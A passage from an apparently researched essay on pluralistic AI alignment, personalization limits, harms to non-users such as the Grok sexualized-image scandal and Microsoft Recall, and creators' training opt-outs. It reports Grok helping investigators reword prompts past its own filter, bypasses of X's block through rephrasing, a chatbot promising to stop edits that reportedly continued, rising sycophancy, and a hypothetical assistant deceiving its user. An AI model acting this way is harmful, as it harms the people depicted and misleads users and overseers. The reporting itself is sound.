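If most people keep the default, it matters who shaped it. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each read five prompts with a model's responses, all on gender-related subjects, and rated every response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The model had no safety filtering, so that participants would see a wide range of problems. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different prompts and responses.

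People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different groups' ratings, using equal amounts of data from each group in a comparison. They had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results:

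| Training ratings compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences are between 3 and 5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness, although liberals had rated it more harshly. Training on stricter ratings may make a model's responses more emotionally aware. It's also possible that GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to the standards of liberal and White participants. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because experts can share a standard that other people reject.

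Technical choices made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. The difference, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings on the same measure. A five-point rating scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. On toxicity and emotional awareness together, the training algorithm Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which learns from scores for several answers at once, reduced it by 0.020.

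When Ali and colleagues kept only the cases where all raters agreed, toxicity fell by just 0.039. This rule discards most of the data, so the small drop may be partly due to having too few examples.

Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, at 0.229 compared with 0.242, so this study doesn't show that averages are always harmful. An average still moves when a few people find a response very toxic, whereas a majority vote ignores them. But all these models gave everyone the same behavior, and the test measured its toxicity by a single standard, so it doesn't show whether people who disagreed with that standard were happier. Engineers who choose a rating scale or an algorithm are therefore making decisions about everyone's default, usually without users knowing.

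### Personalization within limits

Bounded personalization is personalization inside limits that no user can change. Kirk and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2023, when the main chat products didn't yet learn from individual users. Their framework has three tiers. At the top tier, the company that provides the model must block material that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. At the second, that company or another one that builds a product on the model may add its own rules, such as requiring the assistant to present several views on whether to legalize cannabis. Users can then choose anything within those limits, and no tier can override the ones above it.

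This framework sorts decisions by who makes them, while Gârbacea sorts behaviors by their effects. Style, tone, length and technical level mainly affect the user, so users should control them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties should be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users fall in between. Here Gârbacea would allow personalization as long as users can see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

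The rule about effects works well in extreme cases but helps less with those in between. An answer about immigration mainly affects the reader when she reads it, but it affects other people when she votes. A shared default also influences how people discuss such topics. Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively. Personalized and uniform assistants can change public debate in opposite directions.

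Gârbacea also answers several objections to personalization, including that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that these users have nothing better to compare the models with, and that a high average can hide a badly served minority. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) provides some support for this, finding that overall rankings of models failed to capture the individual preferences of most users. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, but these are weaker evidence because such tasks favor a model that has information about the user.

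Another objection is that auditors can't hold a company to account if its assistant behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea replies that the limits would stay the same for all users, so auditors could check those. This is reasonable in principle but hard to do in practice, because an auditor would have to know that no combination of personal settings breaks a limit. Kirk and colleagues admit that a system that keeps adapting to each user is hard to evaluate.

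A setting that seems to affect only style can also change how honest a model is. *The Alignment Floor* (2026) reports that the instruction to "be enthusiastic" raised the rate of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 30% to 50% in a model with only light safety training. The same instruction had no effect on a strongly trained model. A company might therefore be able to offer a choice of tone safely if it first makes the model honest enough that the tone doesn't make it more sycophantic.

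### When a setting harms the person who chose it

Suppose a user believes a false rumor about a medicine and has told her assistant to be supportive. The more closely the assistant adapts to her, the less likely she may be to learn that she is wrong. Kirk and colleagues call this bias reinforcement and note that language models already tend to repeat the assumptions in a user's question. Gârbacea adds that an assistant that perfectly fits a person's current values could remove the friction that leads people to revise those values.

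Gârbacea's reply is to satisfy preferences subject to a constraint, so that the assistant suits the user but still exposes her to other views. Many people don't want to be trapped in a bubble, and the system could learn that preference as well. This works for users who do want to be challenged. For someone who doesn't, the company would be overruling her for her own good. That may be right when she asks about medicine, but it's no longer a case of giving each user what she prefers. (Settings that turn off protections raise the same problem more sharply.)

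Adaptation can also work against a user without reinforcing her beliefs. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, consider a person and an AI system working as a team whose success is measured externally. A system that adapts to its partner may learn to make up for her weaknesses, sometimes by deceiving her. For example, a saleswoman might habitually overestimate her customers' interest. If success is measured by the number of contracts, her AI assistant could learn to understate that interest because she works harder when it does. Sales would rise, but she would be deciding based on false information and would not learn to judge customers better.

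Swaminathan and Danks think such compensation may be justifiable under some conditions. It is easiest to defend when the user asked for it. A person who is always late, for example, might tell her assistant to show every appointment ten minutes early, and she could cancel this whenever she liked. The saleswoman doesn't know what her assistant is doing, so she can't cancel it. Gârbacea proposes that users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. This would help the saleswoman only if the record included the assistant's tactics as well as her preferences.

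Gârbacea replies less convincingly to the general worry about manipulation, arguing that a system built for the majority also manipulates people by making them more alike. A uniform system does influence its users, but a personalized system is more dangerous because it can pick the argument that will work on a particular person. The better reply is that users can have personalization without secrecy.

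A collective veto is unnecessary as long as the assistant's behavior harms only the user. She needs to know what the assistant is doing and have a setting that stops it.

### Who sets the limits

In their 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues left open which principles should decide what belongs in the tiers that companies control, and they expect companies to differ. One developer might allow users to adapt its model to far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions. Users could then choose between companies, which is exit in Hirschman's sense and has the limits described earlier.

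Gârbacea wants "transparent deliberation and contestable processes" to set the limits and compares them to the procedures by which legal systems make rules for people with different values. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't specify who would take part or how they would decide. Freedman's voting procedure could fill part of that gap, because people can see the votes and inspect the rule that combines them. Somebody still has to choose the jurors and the rule, and neither choice is neutral. When Freedman mixed simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the most common winner depended on the voting rule for two of the three questions.

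A personal setting can't settle this dispute, because the limits apply to every user. Someone who thinks the limits are too strict can't loosen them for her own use, since a limit that each user could remove would just be another default. Someone who thinks the limits are too loose can make her own assistant more cautious, but that doesn't change what other people's assistants will do. Both have to persuade the company or the legislature to change the limits.

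## Which harms reach people who never use the system?

A non-user is someone who is affected by an AI system but does not use it. Non-users have no settings of their own, so the company's limits on the system matter a great deal to them. If Paula closed her account with the photo-editing assistant, she would become a non-user but would be no safer.

Other people's use can reach a non-user in at least five ways, and her own refusal does something different in each:

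| How it reaches her | What she can stop by herself | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Users alter or generate pictures of her | The supply of new photos, if she no longer posts any | Edits of every picture that other people already have |
| Users record her | Recordings of meetings that she declines to join | Recordings on other people's devices |
| A model infers things about her | The use of her own records, where the law lets her withdraw them | Predictions from what her friends and similar people have revealed |
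| An institution uses AI to judge her | Some fully automated decisions, in some countries | Human decisions that rely on AI, and comparisons with people whom AI has ranked |
| She lives among the outputs | AI in her own work | Everything that other people make with it |

### Individual, collective and societal harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), sorts the harms of AI by whose interests they wrongfully set back. Individual harm affects a particular person. Collective harm affects a group and consists of the harms to its members. Societal harm affects an interest of society as a whole, such as equality or the rule of law, and exceeds the sum of individual losses.

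A facial recognition system that works badly on people with darker skin can cause individual, collective and societal harm. A man whom the police wrongly arrest because of it suffers individual harm. People who share his skin color suffer collective harm, since each of them runs a higher risk of wrongful arrest. Unequal policing also harms society as a whole, including the many citizens whom the police will never stop.

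Smuha objects that the law relies too much on individuals to protect themselves by refusing consent or suing. A person may not know that a system has harmed her, or may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. She may also have consented to the system, but her consent doesn't cover its effects on other people. Smuha therefore looks to environmental law, where public bodies monitor pollution and organizations can go to court without first finding an injured individual. An opt-out has the same weakness as individual consent because it addresses, at best, one person's share of the harm.

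### How Grok altered photographs on request

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or underwear, and Grok's account posted the altered picture in the same thread. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users had Grok undress them, place them in sexualized positions and sometimes show them suffering physical harm.

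On January 2, a South Carolina woman posted a photo of herself fully clothed. By the next day, Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the lawsuit she filed three weeks later as Jane Doe. The suit alleges that the picture stayed up for three days, that more than a hundred people viewed it and that X refused to take it down. The picture had no label identifying it as AI-generated, and Doe worried that her employer or coworkers would think she had taken it herself.

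The most widely quoted figure for Grok's output of sexualized images on X is 6,700 an hour, which Bloomberg published in January. It comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, who counted the pictures that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone among those Grok's account posted during 24 hours on January 5 and 6. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) presents the figure as a count of nonconsensual deepfakes, but a picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. On the other hand, the count left out anything people made privately with the standalone Grok app.

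The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a longer period. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account made between December 29 and January 8, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* (2026). From this sample, the group estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, or roughly 11,400 an hour. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which the group scaled up to an estimate of 23,338 (101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335). With so few cases, sampling error could easily have moved that estimate by 20% in either direction. Vergnolle treats the figure as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, which is more than the study can support. The study could not establish whether the images were illegal, whether the people in them had consented or whether the original photographs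 were already sexualized.

### X's restrictions and their gaps

X first responded on January 8 by limiting the tool to paying subscribers. This stopped free users from asking for edits in a public reply to Grok, but Thubron notes that they could still edit images on X's desktop site, in the X app by long-pressing a picture, or in the separate Grok app.

Even without these gaps, the measure would have given the women little protection. If 1,000 people might alter a woman's photo and 50 of them subscribe, the restriction stops the other 950. But the 50 subscribers probably include some of the most determined people, and as in Paula's case, one person may be enough to cause the harm. Doe's lawsuit accuses xAI of turning the abuse into a paid feature.

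On January 14, X said that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user subscribed. X also promised to block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal, and it applied this block in the United Kingdom.

Indonesia had already blocked Grok temporarily, and Malaysia had followed a day later, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). The British media regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. A national block works as a collective veto within the country's borders. Indonesia's block protected people, presumably including some who had used Grok only to answer questions, from new pictures made by users in Indonesia. But a user in another country could still alter an Indonesian woman's photo.

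Journalists soon found ways around X's block. The Verge could still undress pictures of real women in the UK with free accounts, often just by rephrasing the request. The standalone app also reportedly kept producing such images (Engadget, *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*). In February, Reuters found that Grok would sexualize pictures of people even when the prompt said they had not consented (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*). Grok complied less often in a second round of tests, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so a general-purpose chatbot can evidently refuse them.

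The official inquiries moved more slowly. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law, but it had not yet issued a provisional view. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the standalone chatbot from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content. The European Commission was still investigating in December, when an EU ban on AI tools for digitally undressing people took effect.

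On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. Virginia's investigators allege that Grok helped them get past its own filter. When they asked why an edit had been blocked, they say, Grok identified the words responsible, wrote a replacement prompt and then carried it out. X's safety team has blamed users who deliberately broke its terms of service. Both explanations may be true, but the filter gives the person in the picture little protection if Grok helps users rephrase forbidden requests.

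### Why staying away from Grok protected nobody

Whether Doe used Grok herself made no difference. Someone else wrote the request, Grok's account published the result, and she had no setting that applied to either step.

Some women tried to refuse anyway. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, publicly told Grok that she did not consent. According to Business Standard's *Mother of one of Elon Musk's children sues xAI over explicit images* (2026), Grok replied that it would not use or change her images again without her clear permission. St. Clair says the pictures kept coming. Grok's reply sounded like a subject-level block, but if her account is right, the software had no such block.

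St. Clair's use of X may have complicated her position. After she sued, she faced a countersuit based on X's terms of service. She told Fortune (2026) that those terms were irrelevant because she was suing over images made of her, not over her use of the platform.

Leaving X would not have solved the problem either. Users had found photographs of St. Clair as a minor, so what she posted in January hardly mattered. The British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over images, including a video made from a television interview she gave. She had condemned the practice on X on January 6, and from about January 11 users requested the same kind of pictures of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). In Smuha's terms, Asato suffered an individual harm. If other women in politics conclude that it is safer to keep quiet, the harm is also societal,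 because everybody has an interest in hearing from them.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, found sexualized pictures of herself under a photo she had posted on X, which showed her in a fur coat and hijab. She sued xAI and X on November 18. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes her complaint, which alleges that after she reported the images, they "were just hidden from Plaintiff's view while remaining viewable to all other users." If that is true, X gave her only a personal filter, like the one in Paula's example.

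The police advised her to make her account private, which could keep strangers away from her future photos. But she runs a public website, so hiding from the public would be much harder for her than spending a minute in a menu is for Ingrid.

### What a rule against revealing clothing misses

X's January block concerned revealing clothing, but an edit can violate a person's wishes while revealing very little. In September 2026, a French left-wing deputy posted a photograph of a young woman crossing a street in a hijab and a long pink dress. The next day Julien Odoul, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, posted an AI-edited version that showed her with uncovered hair, wearing a sleeveless top and trousers. The woman was unknown to the public and had posted neither picture, so a private account would not have protected her.

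The Guardian then tested whether ordinary chatbots would make this kind of edit, using an AI-generated picture of a woman. SmarterArticles and Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* describe the results, which the newspaper published on October 1:

| Request | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hijab | Complied | Complied | Refused, then complied when asked to make the woman look more "Western" |
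| Remove a nun's habit | Complied | No result given | Complied |
| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Complied | No result given | Complied after a change of wording |
| Remove a dress | Refused | Refused | No result given |

Anthropic's Claude answered that it would not remove the hijab, but Claude does not edit images, so its answer doesn't show what an image tool would do. When Arab News ran its own similar test, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all removed the hijab.

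The tests included too few requests to show how often these systems comply, and the picture didn't show a real person. But ChatGPT and Grok consistently treated requests to remove dresses differently from requests to remove head coverings. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress could expose the body. Chatbots' explanations of their own rules are unreliable (Doe received a reply from Grok saying it couldn't edit images at all), but this one matches the results.

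Real users do ask for such edits. Tenbarge reports in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* that WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between January 6 and 9. In about 5% of them, users had asked Grok to remove religious or cultural clothing from a woman or add it. One user had Grok remove three women's hijabs and dress them in revealing outfits, and the picture was viewed more than 700,000 times.

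Image tools sometimes remove a hijab even when no user requests it. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, an opinion piece in Dawn, reports that 22 of 25 paid image and headshot tools replaced the hijab with invented hair when the writer uploaded photographs of women wearing one. BOOM's *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* found that vague prompts such as "remove the terrorist", which don't mention clothing, led Grok to erase people from images on the basis of their clothes and appearance.

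Al-Khatahtbeh alleges several of these harms together. Her complaint describes pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, one without her hijab and original outfit, and others with a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. According to the complaint, the removal of the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity." Her allegations are unproven, but they show the limits of the January rule. If it worked perfectly, it would prevent the bikini pictures, but not one that only uncovered her hair or added the slur.

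The rule therefore better protects people whose modesty mostly concerns the parts of the body that a bikini leaves bare. Sikh men, nuns and women who wear a hijab may be just as distressed by an edit that their neighbors would consider trivial. This is a collective harm in Smuha's sense, and it falls on groups that the rule appears to treat like everyone else.

Gemini's first refusal, which stated that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the subject's consent, suggests a different rule. That rule would apply to a hijab as well as a dress. But applied strictly, it would also stop a woman who no longer wears a hijab from removing it from her own old photographs, unless the company could confirm her identity.

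### Recording the people on the other side of the screen

Microsoft's Recall takes a picture of a Windows user's screen every few seconds and uses AI to make the contents searchable, so she can find a document or conversation she half remembers. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. After security researchers criticized it, the company encrypted the stored pictures and made the feature opt-in. Its general release began in April 2025.

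These changes mainly protect the owner of the computer. Suppose Paula leaves Recall off and sends Ingrid a message that will delete itself after an hour. If Ingrid uses Recall, her computer may save a screenshot of the message and keep it after the message is deleted. Paula has opted out on the only computer she controls, and she isn't notified that Ingrid uses Recall.

The risk grows with the size of the group. If Paula writes to 19 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of running Recall, the probability that at least one of their computers can record what she wrote is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. She would need all 19 to opt out to rule this out.

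Signal, an encrypted messaging app, responded in May 2025 by adding a setting to its Windows 11 app that marks the window as protected content. The setting uses a mechanism designed to stop people from copying films, and Recall captures a blank space instead of the chat. Signal turned the setting on by default, so it protects Paula's messages on Ingrid's computer without either of them doing anything.

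Ingrid can still switch the setting off or photograph her screen with a phone. Signal also acknowledged that the setting may interfere with screen readers, which some blind people need to use the app. But ordinary carelessness no longer exposes Paula, because someone has to decide to record her, as was usually the case before computers did it automatically.

### Being predicted and judged

A person can keep her own data private and still be fairly predictable from what her friends disclose. In *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019), James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell used the posts of nearly 14,000 Twitter users to estimate how well an ideal method could predict a person's next words from her own earlier posts or from those of her contacts. The contacts' posts alone offered about 95% of the potential accuracy, and eight or nine contacts were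 enough to match the person's own posts. This suggests that closing an account removes less information than one would think, but the result is a theoretical limit on predicting words and doesn't show that any company can work out someone's health or politics equally well.

Strangers' data can have the same effect. Suppose an employer trains a model on 10,000 former employees, and it learns that 30% of those with long commutes quit within a year, compared with 20% of the rest. When Paula applies for a job, the model can apply the 30% figure to her as soon as it has her address. Even if she had once worked there and could withdraw her record, removing one case in 10,000 would barely change either percentage.

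An opt-out has more force when an institution makes a decision about a particular person. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

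Even so, the right covers only her own file, and AI still affects the competition she is in. If 200 people apply for a job and Paula alone insists on a human reader, that reader will compare her with 199 people whom the software has ranked. Some of them may also have used a chatbot to write a better application.

### Benefits to non-users

Other people's use of AI can also help someone who never uses it. For example, a radiologist's software may find cancer in a woman's mammogram. In the earlier formula, hᵢⱼ is then negative, so subtracting it raises her welfare.

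A Swedish trial called MASAI tested AI-assisted breast cancer screening on about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and rated each scan's risk, so that most scans needed only one radiologist. According to results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. The higher detection rate doesn't prove that the women lived longer, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble. But a ban on AI in the clinic would affect these patients as well as the radiologists.

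One use can help and harm the same person. Suppose a colleague records a meeting with an AI note-taker. Paula loses 0.2 because she dislikes having her remarks on file, but she gains 0.5 from a summary of the part she missed. Her hᵢⱼ is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and she would be worse off if the company banned the note-taker. For a participant who had confided something about his health, the figure could easily be positive. Objectors tend to mention only the costs and companies only the benefits, so anyone who wants to know the total has to ask about both. (A positive total would not make up for what Doe suffered, since the patients in Sweden gained nothing from it.)

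### How sensible choices make everyone's work more alike

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, present a mathematical model of an unintended effect. Each user wants a slightly different output from an AI system, such as text in her own style. If she gives the system no information, it produces a default output that reflects the average preference. She can describe her taste in more detail, which takes effort, or do the work without AI, which takes a fixed amount of effort. She chooses whatever minimizes the sum of her effort and the mismatch between the output and her taste.

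In an invented example, a user can accept the default, write a detailed prompt or work alone. Her loss from a mismatch is the square of the distance left between her taste and what she gets. Writing the prompt halves that distance but adds 3 to her loss, and working alone removes the distance but adds 9. If her taste is 4 away from the default, she loses 4² = 16 by accepting it, 3 + 2² = 7 by writing the prompt and 9 by working alone, so she writes the prompt.

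| Distance of her taste from the default | Her best choice | Distance of her output from the default | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the default | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Write a detailed prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Write a detailed prompt | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Work alone | 6 | 0 |

The mismatch is greatest for the user at 4. Castro and colleagues prove more generally that the people whose output ends up furthest from their taste fall between the most typical and the most unusual. The most unusual people find the system so unhelpful that they don't use it, so they keep their own style.

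Suppose that equal numbers of people have each of these tastes, spread evenly on both sides of the default. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the default, is 15.5 for their tastes and about 10.6 for their output. Each user has made the best choice for herself, but their combined output is about a third less varied than their tastes. If nobody could work alone, the user at 6 would write a prompt and end up at 3, and the output's variance would fall to 3.8.

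The effect can compound when a company trains its next model on these outputs, because the new model is trained on fewer unusual examples and is harder to steer away from the default. If a detailed prompt now closes only a third of the distance and everyone has to use AI, the variance falls again, from 3.8 to 1.7. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral" and show that all output can eventually become identical when everyone uses AI and tastes vary only within fixed limits.

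The option to work alone prevents that. In the example, the user at 4 would now lose about 10.1 with the prompt and 9 without AI, so she stops using the system. The variance then rises from 10.6 to about 13.3. The model's simulations follow a similar cycle. Variety declines until more of the unusual users leave, and their work then makes the next round of training data more varied.

Bias spreads in much the same way. If a company's model leans slightly to the left or right, the texts people write with it lean the same way, even when those users try to correct for it. A model that underrepresents unusual tastes mostly harms the people who have them and hardly benefits the majority, who would have accepted the default anyway.

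These results describe rational users in a simplified world and don't establish how much variety has disappeared. Castro and colleagues do cite an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in which AI assistance made individual short stories more creative but also more similar. Readers may think this a good trade because each story is better, but those who read many may notice the similarity.

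A reader who never uses AI can't opt out of reading more uniform writing, since she has no control over how other people write. She can keep her own writing distinctive, which benefits other readers and the users of a later model that learns from more varied text. But her work is a tiny part of what other people read, so protecting the model against uniformity depends on many unusual people continuing to work without AI.

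## Can creators protect themselves by opting out of AI training?

Companies train image models on pictures they copy from the web, so an illustrator who never uses AI may still have helped to build it. She may want to keep her drawings out of the models and to keep earning a living when anyone can generate a picture for a few cents. Opting out removes only her own work from training. This partly achieves the first aim but does almost nothing for the second, because a model trained on other people's work can still compete with her.

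### From request to effect

Suppose Marta, an illustrator, wants to keep the drawings on her website out of AI training. She would probably start with robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) which pages to leave alone. If she excludes every crawler, search engines can't read her site and clients will have trouble finding her. If she excludes only AI crawlers, she has to list them by name and update the list whenever a new one appears.

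The robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have promised to follow it, according to de Champris's *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a technology-industry site. But in *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to the European Commission, the nonprofit Creative Commons complained of "no respect for existing tools", including robots.txt. Marta can look for known crawlers in her site's records, but a crawler that hides its identity looks like an ordinary visitor.

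Her file also applies only to her own site. If publishers who commissioned 80 of the drawings display them too, a crawler that obeys her file can still collect those 80 from the publishers' sites. She could attach a reservation to each image file, so that it travels with the picture. De Champris objects that websites routinely strip such information and that anyone can alter it. The industry has an interest in making this objection, but stripping hurts Marta too, because it removes her reservation.

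In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of web text and removed every site whose robots.txt excluded AI crawlers as of January 2025. Documents that shared a passage of about 50 words with material from the New York Times site made up 0.354% of the collection before the removal and 0.267% after it, a drop of only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

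Older datasets are another problem. Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use, follows the instructions in force when it copies a page. If it copied Marta's site in 2022, her new file doesn't remove that copy. Developers can check the archive against current instructions, as Fan and colleagues did, but this is voluntary.

Her request has even less effect on models that already exist. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model, so there is no single file of Marta's drawings to delete. Researchers are developing ways to make a model "unlearn" material, but the surest method is to train it again without her work, which is expensive. Her request may therefore affect the next model while people keep using the old ones.

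Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found that an image model did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Committee Endorses Licensing-first Approach To AI And Copyright* reports that the Getty case is now under appeal.

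### What the EU opt-out covers

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this copying is allowed unless the owner has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. This opt-out doesn't bind universities and other research organizations that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception with no opt-out.

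The German photographer Robert Kneschke ran into several of these limits. In 2021, while building a dataset of images and captions, the nonprofit LAION downloaded one of his photographs from the site of a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court dismissed his claim against LAION in 2024 under the research exception. He lost an appeal in December 2025, partly because the judges did not consider the agency's terms, written in ordinary language, machine-readable by 2021 standards. Slaughter and May expects the German courts to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice (*EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI*, 2026).

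That court has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar addressed the question in his opinion of November 3, 2026, in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company had brought against Google over its chatbot Gemini. He advised the court to set aside the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) summarizes his provisional view that the exception in principle covers training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not reserved her rights.

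The opinion isn't binding, but the court follows most such opinions and will rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules*. The European Publishers Council (2026), in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense*, reads Szpunar's reasoning as support for reservations written in ordinary language, which modern AI can understand. If the judges agree, Marta could opt out with a sentence in her site's terms. She wouldn't have to learn a technical protocol, but that sentence wouldn't protect the copies on her publishers' sites.

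The wording matters because Europe still has no agreed technical standard. EU law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect reservations, and the Commission has been trying to draw up a list of accepted ways to express them. Participants disagreed at a first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. In a wider consultation, which closed on November 3, it asked about a central registry of opt-outs and whether courts should presume that a developer used a work if it hasn't met its transparency obligations. As the publishers' council points out, owners often have no way to find out whether anyone has used their work.

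### The British proposal

In Britain, by contrast, the copyright exception for text mining covers only non-commercial research, according to Mondaq's *UK Update On Copyright In The Age Of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A company that copies Marta's drawings there for commercial training therefore presumably needs her permission. In December 2024, the government proposed to let companies copy works unless the owners opted out.

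Only 3% of respondents to the UK government's consultation supported its plan to allow AI training on copyrighted work unless rightsholders opted out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. On March 18, 2026, the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option. Baroness Keeley, who chairs a House of Lords committee on the subject, later said that the opt-out would have been unworkable and placed "an unfair burden on individual rightsholders" (Communications and Digital Committee).

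The government no longer prefers the opt-out, but it has not ruled it out. PetaPixel's *UK Creatives Score Victory Against AI Companies in Training Dispute* (2026) reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for licensing their training data, told the Times that "virtually everything is still on the table", including the opt-out. In August, the government said in its reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* that it was still reviewing how creators can control their work online. On October 13, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to the minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take, and asked who was now responsible for the policy.

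### One illustrator in a million

Even an opt-out that worked perfectly would do little for Marta's income. Suppose a company trains an image model on the work of one million illustrators, including Marta, and competition from the model costs each of them $5,000 a year in lost commissions (these numbers are invented). If every illustrator's work contributes equally to the harm, opting out would reduce Marta's loss by $5,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or half a cent a year.

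Her withdrawal also saves each of the others half a cent, about $5,000 in total. If opting out takes her an hour that she values at $20, she again faces the public-goods problem, because opting out leaves her worse off even though it saves illustrators as a group far more than it costs her.

The equal-contribution assumption is also too generous. Models usually gain less from additional data as they get more of it, partly because many works teach them similar things. Suppose instead that each illustrator's loss is

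$5,000 × (N / 1,000,000)^0.1,

where N is the number of illustrators whose work remains. Marta's withdrawal then saves her only a twentieth of a cent a year, and mass withdrawals also achieve much less:

| Who withdraws | Loss to each illustrator, equal contributions | Loss to each illustrator, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Marta alone | $4,999.995 | $4,999.9995 |
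| Half of them | $2,500 | $4,665 |
| 99% of them | $50 | $3,155 |

Competition from the model is therefore a shared harm. Marta's own drawings matter more when a user asks for a picture "by Marta". A model that was never trained on them may not be able to imitate her style, so opting out can be worthwhile even if it doesn't affect the competition she faces from the model in general.

### How much models lose when they respect opt-outs

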